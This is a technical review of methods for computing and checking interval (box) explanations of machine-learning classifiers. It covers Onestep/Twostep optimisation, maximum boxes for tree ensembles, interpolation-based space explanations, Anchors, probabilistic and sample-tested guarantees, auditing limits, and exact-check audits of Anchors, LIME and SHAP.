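Tree ensembles don't need a step size, because the algorithm can treat the intervals between the trees' thresholds as categories and add them one by one. Izza and colleagues tried this on random forests of 100 trees trained on 38 datasets. They write in their abstract that it takes not much more computation than finding an abductive explanation, and this is true of most of the datasets. On half of them, finding and inflating an explanation took less than half a second on average. But the average was 28 seconds on a dataset of spoken vowels and 144 seconds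 on one about breast cancer prognosis, where deletion alone had taken 0.8 seconds. The slow datasets have continuous features that the trees cut into many intervals. Nothing could be widened on three datasets, because they have only yes/no features. Widening a yes/no feature would mean freeing it, which deletion had already ruled out.

### Finding each bound by optimisation

Instead of approaching a bound in steps, a solver can look for the nearest counterexample directly. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* calls this method Onestep. For the upper limit of the quiz range, the problem is:

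minimise Q subject to 5 ≤ Q ≤ 10, R = 8, 0 ≤ X ≤ 10, 0 ≤ H ≤ 10, and the prediction is not B.

The answer is 6⅔, the lowest quiz mark above 5 at which some student gets a different grade. Onestep sets the bound just below it. If the problem has no solution, the range extends to the end of the domain. Each feature needs two such problems, one for each bound. For a linear classifier, they are linear programs. For a ReLU network, they also include on/off variables for the network's units.

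An exact bound can still be a bad choice, because widening one feature's interval can leave less room to widen the others. In the paper's example, a linear classifier labels an iris with a sepal width of 3.4, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.3 as setosa. Onestep first widens the sepal width interval as far as possible. This uses up the margin by which the flower is classified as setosa, so neither petal measurement can rise above its original value. A second method, Twostep, first gives each feature only a fraction of its possible range, then extends the ranges as far as possible in another pass.

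| Feature | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered | 8 | 13 |

Twostep produces a narrower range for sepal width but covers five more flowers. Total width is a poor measure of how general an explanation is because coverage depends on the product of the widths. For example, two ranges with widths of 1 and 0 cover nothing, although their widths have the same sum as those of two ranges of 0.5 each.

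The researchers compared the two methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features, using linear classifiers and neural networks with one small hidden layer. The abstract's claim that Twostep increases coverage "by up to 72.60% on average across datasets" refers to the average for a single dataset, on types of glass. The neural network's explanations there went from covering 1.46 instances to 2.52, and computation time rose from 0.34 to 0.52 seconds. On banknote data, explanations of the linear classifier went from covering 36 instances to 51, a smaller relative gain but probably a more useful one. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the neural network's explanations covered at most 1.07 instances on average under either method. That count includes the instance being explained, so most of these explanations applied to no other instance in the data.

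The experiments don't measure how much optimisation gains over stepwise widening. The researchers ran Onestep instead of the 2023 algorithm, on the grounds that Onestep improves on it.

### A box that can't grow may still be small

We could also skip deletion and widen all four marks from the start. Izza and colleagues mention this option and say that the features still restricted at the end form an abductive explanation. The grading example shows that this isn't always so. Here are three orders for the student with a B, with exact bounds:

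| Order of widening | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, quiz, exam, project | Q below 6⅔, R from 7 to below 9 | 13.3% |
| Quiz, exam, homework, project | Q below 8⅓, H at most 5, R from 7 to below 9 | 8.3% |
| Project, quiz, exam, homework | R below 9, Q from 1⅔ to below 8⅓, X = 10, H = 5 | 0% |

When the quiz interval is widened first, the homework mark is still fixed at 5, so the coursework is at most 0.3Q + 6.5 and the quiz mark can rise to just below 8⅓. After that, the homework mark can't go above 5 without allowing an A. The explanation now restricts three features, although restricting the quiz and project alone would have been enough.

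The last order gives a worse result. While all the coursework marks are fixed, the coursework is worth 8 and secures the B by itself, so the project mark can fall to 0. The coursework must then always stay at 7 or above. Widening the quiz interval uses up all the remaining room, so the exam and homework marks can't move.

All three explanations are valid, and each is maximal, meaning that extending any of its ranges would let in a counterexample. Only the one from the top row is also a maximum, meaning that no valid box containing this student covers more of the feature space. This follows because the lower corner of any valid box containing this student must get a B, so either the project mark or the coursework mark is at least 7 throughout the box. In the project case, 0.3Q + 0.1H must stay below 3 at the upper corner, and the largest box under that limit lets the homework mark take any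 value. In the coursework case, the coursework mark must stay between 7 and 9, and no such box covers more than about 1.5% of the feature space.

"Largest" also depends on how we measure size. Suppose that 90% of students have a homework mark of 5 or less, that homework marks are spread evenly below 5 and evenly above it, and that the other marks are uniform and independent. The box with the homework condition covers 15% of students and the one without it covers 13.3%, so the longer explanation is now the more general one. Kolárik and colleagues similarly point out that "maximal" is ambiguous for interval explanations, because we could maximise the number of free features or the widths of particular ranges. They suggest volume as one way to resolve the ambiguity.

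### Searching for the largest box

Izza, Ignatiev, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, give a method that finds the maximum. It alternates between two solvers:

1. One solver proposes the largest box that contains the instance and excludes all the counterexamples found so far.
2. The other checks whether the box is valid. If it is, the search ends. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the next proposal has to exclude it.

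The first proposal is the whole feature space. In the grading example, a student with marks of (5, 10, 5, 10) is a counterexample. This student differs from ours only in the project mark, so the project range has to stop below 10. A later counterexample might be (10, 10, 10, 8), which the box can exclude by restricting either the quiz or the homework. Stepwise widening makes this choice by the order of the features, without comparing the options. The proposing solver compares both and picks the one that leaves the larger box.

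The first proposed box to pass the check is a maximum valid box. Every valid box excludes all the counterexamples, so a larger valid one would have been proposed earlier. The search always ends because a tree ensemble divides the feature space into finitely many cells and each counterexample rules out a whole cell. However, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features and with the number of thresholds per feature.

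Coverage is a product of one share per feature, but the solvers require a sum, so the method adds the logarithms of the shares. Each share can be the proportion of the feature's domain or of the training data that the interval covers. Multiplying shares of the training data treats the features as independent. If two features are strongly correlated, a box with high coverage by this measure may contain hardly any real cases.

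The researchers tested the method on 12 numerical datasets and compared it with ordinary inflation. For random forests, average coverage rose from 11.8% to 24.1% on the banknote data and from 0.4% to 4.2% on data about liver disorders. On the iris data it rose only from 9.65% to 9.85%, so ordinary inflation was already close to the maximum there. Individual cases can differ far more than these averages. For one instance in a dataset on protein locations, the largest box was about 6,350 times the size of the inflated one.

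The larger boxes take longer to find. Ordinary inflation averaged less than a second per explanation on every random forest. The search for the maximum averaged 33 seconds across the datasets. The wine data was slowest, at 196 seconds and about 141 proposals per explanation. These times are for the commercial solver Gurobi, which finished every case within the 15-minute limit. A MaxSAT solver given an equivalent formulation ran out of time on 20 of the 25 wine instances.

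*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* argues that the most widely applicable explanation is also the most likely to seem sensible, but it doesn't test this on people. The largest box may restrict more features than necessary, as in the example with low homework marks, and a reader might prefer the shorter explanation.

### Relations that a box can't express

A box sets limits on each feature separately, but many models combine features. In the grading model, a low quiz mark makes up for a high homework mark. What the model actually requires is that the weighted sum stays below 9, whichever marks it comes from:

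0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H < 9 and 7 ≤ R < 9, therefore B.

This rule is valid and covers 19.8% of the feature space, compared with 13.3% for the largest box. It contains the boxes from the first two rows of the table of orders, which each capture part of the same condition.

Kolárik and colleagues give a neural network with the same property. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two ReLU units, and it predicts class 1 when

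max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) ≥ 4 · max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

For the instance (1, 1, 3), the paper's interval explanation is "x₁ from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4", which covers 18.75% of the feature space. This box is valid but not maximal, since x₃ can go down to 2. Extending it raises the coverage to 37.5%, the most that any box around this instance can reach while leaving x₂ free. The paper's alternative is the rule "x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4", which covers 50%. When it holds, x₂ − x₁ − x₃ can't be positive, so the right-hand side is 0 and the network predicts class 1. Solving for the worst case, x₂ = 4, gives a still broader rule, 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16, which covers 73.3%.

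*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deriving such rules automatically. A space explanation is any logical formula over the features that guarantees the class, so valid boxes are a special case. The method uses Craig interpolation. If two formulas A and B can't both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share.

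A prediction can be explained with an interpolant of two formulas, A and B. A is the instance, or any explanation already known to be valid. B combines the model, the feature domains and the condition that the prediction is different. A and B share only the feature variables, so the interpolant is a formula over the features. The interpolant contradicts B, so no input that satisfies it can receive another class, which makes it valid. It also covers every input that A covers, because it follows from A. The solver builds the interpolant from its proof that A and B are incompatible, and needs no further checks.

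The grading example shows where the new condition comes from. The student's marks give a coursework mark of 8, and an A through coursework requires at least 9. One proof of the contradiction computes the weighted sum of the marks and compares 8 with 9. Any threshold between the two separates the student from the counterexamples. A "strong" interpolant puts the threshold at the student's own mark, so coursework must be at most 8. A "weak" one requires only that coursework be below 9, and a middle setting gives 8.5. Applying the weak setting to the project mark as well gives the rule above. The result depends on the proof, so a solver that found a different proof could return a different rule.

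Labbaf and colleagues compared the approaches on a neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 units. The averages per explanation were:

| Method | Features no longer fixed | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Abductive, then widened to ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
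| Interpolation from the instance | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolation from the abductive explanation | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Interpolation from the ranges | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

The solver calls in the last two rows exclude those needed to produce the starting explanation. The researchers used their own implementation to get the figures for ranges, because the 2023 software handled only trees. They also set a strict limit on the number of widening attempts, so a search with more attempts might have widened more than 79% of the features.

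Interpolation from the instance was faster than every alternative, but the comparison doesn't show that it covers more than the ranges do. When the researchers tested whether one region contained the other, they found that each covered inputs the other missed. Only interpolation that starts from the ranges is certain to cover at least as much as they do, and here it gave strictly larger regions.

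The formulas are also hard to read. A reader can take in nine ranges but would struggle with 51 inequalities, each of which may combine several medical measurements. Labbaf and colleagues can remove redundant conditions, which reduces the average number to 6.4 but increases the time from 0.04 to about 8 seconds, far longer than the ranges took. On a network that estimates obesity levels, this simplification didn't finish within the two hours allowed for the dataset.

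Interpolating only a few chosen features and keeping the others at the instance's values takes less computation. The researchers used this method to show how age and cholesterol jointly affect the predicted risk. The resulting picture follows the model's decision boundary closely, but the guarantee applies only to patients who match the original patient on the other 11 features.

The researchers compared interpolation with VeriX, a tool that computes abductive explanations with one query per pixel, on images of handwritten digits. As the images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX slowed down sharply while interpolation stayed fairly stable. When the researchers added hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX. They attributed this to their solver, which has no optimisations for neural networks.

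## The case for accepting a high measured precision

Most exact checks need the model's internals. A customer's lawyer who can only submit applications to a bank's scoring service doesn't have these, but can still use sampling, which requires only submitting inputs and reading the predictions. We draw random inputs from the box, run the model on each and count how many get the instance's class. If all of 59 draws do, we can say with 95% confidence that the precision is above 95%, because a box with a lower precision would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of features or the type of model.

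Tolerating a few exceptions also lets explanations use fewer features and wider intervals. In the grading example, we can drop the quiz and explain the B by the project mark alone. The gain can be much greater when a model has many features. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) uses a test model with 30 features that predicts one class when the absolute values of the first 15 add up to less than 7.5. For an instance whose features are all zero, the largest valid box keeps each of the first 15 between −0.5 and 0.5. If 1 in 100 inputs in the box may be an exception, each can range from about −0.74 to 0.74, which makes the box nearly 400 times as large.

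The exceptions may also be too rare to matter. If a rule about loans fails for one applicant in 75,000, typing errors on application forms probably cause more wrong predictions than the rule does. The bank might have to add a condition to remove that last exception, and every reader would have to check it. This argument is strong when future inputs resemble the sampled ones, but much weaker when people can choose their inputs with the rule in mind.

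### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that the instance satisfies and that has a precision of at least τ:

Pr over z ~ D(z | A) of [ f(z) = f(x) ] ≥ τ, and A(x) = 1

Here f is the model, x is the instance, A is the rule, and D is the perturbation distribution, which generates variations of the instance. D(z | A) is D restricted to inputs that satisfy A. The paper sets τ to 0.95.

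The meaning of that 95% depends on D. For tables, Anchors keeps the rule's conditions fixed and takes the other values together from a single row of a validation dataset. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words similar to the originals. For images, it keeps some patches and superimposes another picture on the rest, which the paper itself calls "quite unrealistic".

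Since samples can't reveal the exact precision, the method settles for

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05.

Up to 5% of the inputs an anchor covers may therefore be exceptions, and there is a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and exceptions are more common than that.

The search builds a rule from nothing:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It forms candidates by adding one condition that the instance satisfies.
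3. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling. An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides where to spend the samples. It repeatedly compares the candidates that look best with the rival that could still turn out better, and stops when the possible difference is within a tolerance of 0.1.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends each of them in the next round.
5. If a candidate might or might not reach τ, it continues sampling until the confidence interval lies entirely above or below τ. Among the rules that pass, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

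For the student with a B, the empty rule has a precision of 31%, the share of all students who get that grade under uniform marks. Adding "project between 7 and 8.8" raises the precision to 99.1%, so Anchors would accept this rule if 7 to 8.8 is one of its bins. The user must divide numerical features into bins beforehand, and *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* criticises Anchors because it cannot adjust those bins during the search.

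A tolerance of 5% doesn't always make a rule short. The Anchors rule for one person whose predicted income was close to the model's decision boundary needed nine conditions. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely. If it happens, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising τ.

The paper includes a small test on people, which is missing from most work on formal explanations. The researchers asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one anchor, all the students' predictions on income data were correct, compared with 68% after one explanation from LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight. On data about reoffending, both groups reached 98%. After a second explanation, accuracy on the income data was 87% with anchors and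 90% with LIME. Students with anchors were faster but answered less often. After one explanation, they attempted 43% of the income cases, compared with 89% for LIME. They seem to have understood where a rule applied, which is an advantage even when the rule has exceptions.

In simulations on three datasets, the average precision of anchors on held-out data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to or above the target. Exact checks often find counterexamples to these rules, but the definition of an anchor allows them.

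### Counting the exceptions

Probabilistic abductive explanations also tolerate exceptions, but their precision comes from an exact count. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, fix a set of features at the instance's values and require the model to give the same prediction for at least a share δ of the matching inputs. This δ plays the role of τ in Anchors. They treat all inputs as equally likely and the features as independent. Under that assumption, the stated precision is certain and needs no confidence level.

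Their example is a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. Fixing the first and third features guarantees the prediction. If only the third is fixed, 16 inputs match and 15 of them get the same class, a precision of 93.75%. A reader who accepts 93% precision needs to remember only one feature instead of two.

The search is harder than for ordinary abductive explanations because removing a feature can raise the precision. Suppose marks are uniformly distributed and the threshold is 95%. For the student with marks of (5, 10, 5, 8), fixing the exam, homework and project gives a precision of only 83.3%, because any quiz mark of 8⅓ or more would raise the grade to an A. Fixing only the project gives 99.1%, because the exam is no longer fixed at a perfect mark, which few students get.

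This example also shows a flaw in the paper's basic algorithm, a single deletion pass that checks each removal against the threshold. If the algorithm tests the quiz first, it keeps it, because removing it lowers the set's precision to 83.3%, below the threshold. It then removes the exam and homework and returns {quiz, project}. The quiz is now unnecessary, because the project alone reaches 99.1%. The paper describes the result as locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed, but one pass doesn't guarantee this. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would guarantee it.

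Unlike Anchors, this method needs access to the model's internals. Counting exceptions is also harder than finding one. For classifiers written as logic circuits, finding the smallest such set is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting, and Izza and colleagues expect automated reasoners to remain unable to solve it. Counting is easy for a decision tree because the program can add up the sizes of the leaves' boxes. The paper also covers naive Bayes and several logic-based classifiers, but not neural networks.

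### Boxes tested on samples

The boxes in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* look like valid interval explanations. In the paper's main example, a model rates a 22-year-old woman who wants to borrow €4,000 as a moderate risk. The box includes both sexes, ages 19 to 22, amounts from €4,000 to €5,389, and ranges for her other features. The stated aim is a precision of 1, but the method measures precision on a finite set of inputs. It then repairs the box by removing slices where new samples contain exceptions and adding slices where they contain none.

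The method provides no confidence level for its result, and the paper acknowledges that a box may contain inputs with other predictions. Each evaluation in the repair stage uses 100 samples. Even if all of them agree, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of inputs are exceptions. The repair improved both precision and coverage in the paper's benchmark, but used an average of about 57,000 extra queries per box.

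Havasi and colleagues do give a confidence level. In their experiments, at least 99% of the box's volume must agree with the explanation, with 99% confidence. Their explanations can be any simple model that stands in for the original, and an interval explanation is the special case in which the simple model always predicts the same class. To test a box, they draw

M = ⌈ log δ / log ρ ⌉

random inputs and reject the box if any of them is an exception. With a required share ρ of 0.99 and an error probability δ of 0.01, M is 459. After a rejection, the algorithm adds the exceptions to its list, proposes a new box that avoids them and tests it on fresh draws. Repeated testing increases the chance that a bad box passes by luck, so each test in a search is stricter than the last. The hundredth needs about 1,340 draws.

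The fresh draws are essential. A simpler method would take one large sample and return the biggest box that contains no exceptions from it. With many features, the samples leave large gaps, and a search for the biggest box tends to pick one that lies in those gaps. Havasi and colleagues report that these boxes almost always have a precision near zero. Their algorithm avoids this by starting with ranges for single features and merging them gradually, which keeps the search space small.

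The paper also proves that finding the largest box can be infeasible. In the worst case, the average number of queries needed is at least half the number of ways to choose half of the features, or about 78 million for 30 features. The paper says the problem is infeasible from about ten features, but its bound for ten features is only 126 queries, which is too low to show this.

A box that passes usually has a measured precision of around 99.99%, much higher than the guarantee requires, because boxes that barely meet the requirement rarely pass. In the grading example, the rule about the project alone has a precision of 99.07%, which meets the requirement, but it would pass a test of 459 draws only 1.4% of the time.

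### Trust regions

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube centred on the instance in which an explanation holds everywhere. They measure how well it holds at each input by a score called fidelity. If the samples from a cube contain no violation, the algorithm tries a larger one, and otherwise a smaller one. With Q uniform samples, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum is at least

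1 − exp(−Q · F),

where F is the share of the sampled region whose fidelity is within ε of that minimum. When the explanation is just a class, fidelity is 1 for agreement and 0 for a counterexample. F is then the share of counterexamples, which is exactly what the tester doesn't know. The paper proposes estimating F from the sampled fidelities, so the confidence level is itself an estimate.

The researchers tested three sampling strategies on a model for which they knew the right answer. With ten features, the correct cube extends 0.1 in each direction. At 10,000 queries per region, two strategies returned 0.1 on average and the third returned 0.117. A ten-dimensional cube that is 17% wider has nearly five times the volume, so a small error in width can add a large region in which the explanation may fail.

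Cubes also fit many models poorly because they give every feature the same width. Around the student with a B, the largest valid cube allows each mark to change by just under 1. It covers 0.08% of the feature space, while the largest valid box covers 13.3%.

### A rule with one exception in 75,600

Suppose somebody rounds the quiz limit in the valid explanation from 6.6 up to 7:

Q in [0, 7] and R in [7, 8.8], therefore B.

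A student with marks of (7, 10, 10, 8) has a coursework mark of 2.1 + 6 + 1 = 9.1 and gets an A, so the explanation is invalid. To find the share of counterexamples, let q, x and h be the amounts by which a student falls short of 7 on the quiz, 10 on the exam and 10 on the homework. The coursework mark is then 9.1 − 0.3q − 0.6x − 0.1h, and the student gets an A when

0.3q + 0.6x + 0.1h ≤ 0.1.

If only one mark falls short, q can be at most ⅓, x at most ⅙ and h at most 1. The counterexamples therefore fill a small pyramid in the corner of the box, whose volume is one sixth of the product of those three lengths. The project mark makes no difference, since it stays below 9. Under uniform marks, the share of counterexamples is

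p = (⅙ × ⅓ × ⅙ × 1) / (7 × 10 × 10) = 1/75,600,

or about 1.3 in 100,000. The probability that n random samples miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 samples, that is about e^(−0.132), or 88%. To find at least one with 95% probability, we need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 × 75,600 ≈ 226,500.

The factor is one sixth because the sum has three marks. With ten features it would be 1 in 3.6 million, so corners like this are much harder to find in models with more features.

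The table gives the guarantee behind each method and the chance that this invalid box would pass a test of the size shown.

| Method | What it guarantees about the box | Confidence | Chance that the invalid box passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Precision of at least 95% | 95% | 99.9% with 59 draws |
| Probabilistic abductive explanations | Precision above a chosen threshold, for uniform inputs | Certain | Always, for thresholds up to 99.998% |
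| Regional descriptors | No exceptions among the inputs tried | None given | 99.9% with 100 draws |
| Guarantee regions | At least 99% of the volume agrees | 99% | 99.4% with 459 draws |
| Trust regions | No violation anywhere | 1 − exp(−Q · F), with F unknown | 88% with 10,000 draws |

The box is acceptable by the standards of Anchors, probabilistic abductive explanations and guarantee regions, because its precision is 99.9987%, but their results are not claims of validity.

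How common counterexamples are can depend heavily on the distribution. Suppose that 5% of the students in the box have full marks in both exam and homework, and that their quiz marks are spread evenly from 0 to 7. One in 21 of these students has a quiz mark of at least 6⅔ and gets an A, so at least 1 student in 420 is a counterexample. A sample of 10,000 real students would contain about 24 of them. This favours the way Anchors samples tables, because drawing whole rows from real data preserves such patterns, while drawing each value independently and uniformly does not.

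Missed exceptions aren't confined to constructed examples, as the 2025 study of confined boxes by Lawless and colleagues showed.

### Why a clean sample isn't a proof

Suppose a model gives a B to every student in the box, and we test a million of them. A second model could give those students the same grade but give an A to one student we didn't test. Our results fit both models equally well, although the explanation is valid only for the first. The same argument works for any finite number of tests on continuous features, however we choose the inputs. If we sample 10,000 inputs and find no counterexamples, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000 are counterexamples, but we can't assign any probability to there being none without assumptions about which models are likely.

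Some assumptions about the model do make a proof possible:

- **Finitely many inputs:** if all marks are whole numbers, the box contains 1,936 possible students. Testing them all finds 4 counterexamples.
- **Monotonicity:** for a monotone model, two corners are enough. The upper corner of this box, (7, 10, 10, 8.8), gets an A, so one query does the work of 226,500 samples.
- **Known thresholds:** if we know the thresholds of a tree ensemble, one query per cell is enough, though there may be far too many cells.
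- **A limit on how fast the score changes:** a function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs.

Dhurandhar and colleagues show how the Lipschitz assumption certifies a region without any samples beyond the instance itself. For an explanation that is linear with weights α, matches the model at the instance x and may deviate from it by at most θ̄, every input y is safe if

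‖x − y‖ ≤ θ̄ / (‖α‖ + L).

For an interval explanation, α is zero and the distance is θ̄/L. In the grading model, changing every mark by at most 1 changes the score by at most 1, so L = 1 if we measure distance by the largest change in any mark. The student's score is 8, which is 1 away from both grade boundaries. A single query that returns this score therefore proves that every student whose marks all differ from this student's by less than 1 gets a B. These marks form the same cube as before, which is the largest valid one.

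The query must return the score, since the letter B alone doesn't show how far away the boundary is. We also need to know L, which is hard to establish from queries alone. Many such cubes can cover a larger box, but the number grows quickly. If each cube is half as wide as the box, covering the box takes 2 cubes along each feature, so 30 features require 2^30 cubes, or over a billion.

Knowing that a model is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, usually doesn't help by itself, because a small piece can still lie between the samples. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe an exception, in which fidelity depends only on which piece an input belongs to. If we know the number of pieces and have seen that many different fidelity values, all above the threshold, then we have sampled every piece and no input can fall below the threshold.

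### What an outside auditor can see

The sampling methods so far let the tester choose inputs inside the box, which a regulator or a group of customers may not be able to do. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases from the data, with the model's prediction and the explanation provided for each. In their example, a company screens job applicants and may present its decisions as fairer than they are. The auditor can pool the applicants' records but can't submit new ones.

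An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region that it assigns to the wrong class, so a box's local loss is 1 minus its precision. The auditor chooses a limit γ and tries to estimate how many explanations have a loss of γ or more. Even this can be impossible, depending on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers.

They prove a lower bound for boxes with a constant class, the same form as interval explanations. For any auditor and nearly any continuous data distribution, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

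n = c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) ),

where ε is the larger of two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. They also give an auditing method whose data requirement grows at that rate, so the dependence on λ is close to the best possible.

The audit fails when boxes are small because the auditor can check an explanation only against other cases in the same box. The valid explanation of the B covers 11.9% of students under uniform marks, so 1,000 records would include about 119 to check it against. "Quiz = 5 and project = 8" would match only the student it explains, so a university could invent such explanations and no record would contradict them. Combining weak evidence from many boxes doesn't help, because the proof constructs models that have different shares of bad explanations but look identical to anyone who sees only a few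 cases per box.

The required sample grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each box allows half the range of every feature, and the features are independent and uniform. Then λ is 1/2 to the power of the number of features. With tolerances of 0.01 and the constants in the proof, about 78,000 cases may be too few for 30 features, and 27 billion may be too few for 50.

The result is a worst case, and some audits should be feasible. The anchors in Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test data on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, but they expect much smaller regions for images. An auditor can also refute an individual explanation with a single record that fits the box but has a different prediction. However, when boxes are small, the auditor can't estimate how many other explanations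 are wrong.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model but do not specify what kind. The right to submit their own inputs would be enough to remove the obstacle the paper identifies. An auditor who can draw inputs inside a box needs only 59 of them for the basic test of 95% precision, however small the box is. The company would still have to answer with the same model it uses for real applicants. To prove that a box has no exceptions at all, the auditor would also need the model itself or a reliable assumption about it.

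## How often plausible explanations fail an exact check

A solver with access to the model can determine whether each individual explanation is valid, however small its box. Several research groups have checked thousands of explanations from Anchors and similar methods this way. They found high failure rates, but the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

### The 2019 audit

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with 50 trees per class and up to three tests on each path. The datasets cover earning more than $50,000 a year (adult), loans that go bad (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german). For every distinct case in each dataset, they produced one explanation with Anchors and one with LIME, then used a solver to look for a counterexample to each. If the solver found one, they classed the explanation as optimistic.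 If it didn't, they tried to remove conditions, and classed the explanation as pessimistic if they could remove any without allowing a counterexample and realistic if every condition was necessary.

*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added results for SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into a contribution from each feature. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were optimistic, and therefore invalid.

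| Dataset | Features | Cases | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 9 | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| Compas | 11 | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 60.4% |
| Adult | 12 | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| German | 21 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 63.0% |

Anchors did better than LIME and SHAP on lending but worse than both on the other four datasets. Its valid explanations were rarely redundant, whereas many of theirs were. On the german data, 37% of SHAP explanations passed the check, and all of those contained unnecessary conditions.

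Most of the Anchors rules seem to have failed because they were too short. On the german data they had 2.2 conditions on average, while the valid explanations that replaced them had 9.0. On lending, where Anchors rarely failed, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. A rule that restricts 2 of 21 features leaves 19 free. Even if each of those had only two possible values, there would be more than half a million combinations, and a single exception among them makes the rule optimistic. The failure rates for Anchors mostly rise with the number of features, although five datasets are too few to show that this is the cause.

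LIME failed for a different reason. Its user must choose how many features an explanation should contain, and the researchers used the size of a valid explanation their solver had already found. LIME's explanations therefore had enough features to be valid, but the ones that failed contained the wrong features.

### Repairing and shortening explanations

The same solver can repair an invalid explanation. The algorithm starts from the complete instance and deletes features as usual, but it tests the features outside the invalid explanation first to keep as much of that explanation as it can.

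The Anchors rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile", and the toad, a case in the dataset itself, was a counterexample. The model also uses five features that this rule leaves out, and the repair deals with them first:

1. **Feathers, backbone and legs:** freeing any of these would let another class overtake reptile. A feathered animal, for example, scores 0.2853 as a bird, while the pit viper scores only 0.0290 as a reptile. All three conditions stay.
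2. **Venom:** without venom, the reptile score falls to −0.0445, but no other class scores above −0.0537 as long as the animal has a tail. Venom can go.
3. **Tail:** with venom free, an animal without a tail could score 0.0079 as an amphibian and beat reptile. The tail stays.

The algorithm then tests the four original conditions. It drops hair and teeth because the model never uses them, and it keeps "no milk" and "no fins". The result is the valid six-condition rule given earlier. If the algorithm had tested the tail before venom, it would have kept venom and dropped the tail, producing the only other abductive explanation of this prediction.

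The repaired explanation may not be the closest valid explanation to the original. Finding the closest one can be much harder than the repair, which needs only one check per feature.

Shortening a redundant explanation is simpler because the deletion algorithm starts from the explanation's own conditions instead of the full instance, so it has fewer features to test. In the animal model, "hair and milk, therefore mammal" is valid but redundant. An animal that gives milk scores 0.3615 as a mammal, and no other class can score more than 0.2853, so the milk condition is sufficient without hair.

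On four of the five datasets, checking an Anchors explanation took less time than producing it, and repairs took less than half a second on average. The german dataset was the exception, with 1.3 seconds per check and 8.3 seconds per repair. Finding the shortest valid explanation there took 63 seconds and reduced the average number of conditions from 9.0 to 6.3, which is still almost three times as many as in the Anchors rules.

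### Does a failed rule break a promise?

Anchors explicitly allows up to 5% exceptions, so a counterexample doesn't show that the method failed by its own standard. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) defends the exact check by quoting the paper that introduced Anchors, which says that changes to an instance's other features "do not matter" once an anchor's conditions hold. He argues that if those changes don't matter, the rule should pass the check.

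This criticism of the wording is fair, and a reader who sees only the rule may well take it literally. But in the quoted sentence the rule anchors the prediction "locally", and the formal definition that follows includes the precision threshold. The audit therefore shows that it is unsafe to read Anchors rules as universal statements. It counts a rule with one exception in a million the same as a rule that is wrong half the time, so it doesn't show that the rules have more exceptions than Anchors allows.

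### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) measured how common the exceptions are. They used binarized neural networks, which are easy to translate into logical formulas because their weights and hidden-unit outputs are all either −1 or 1. They combined a network's formula with the Anchors rule and a description of the allowed inputs to find the rule's precision by counting solutions.

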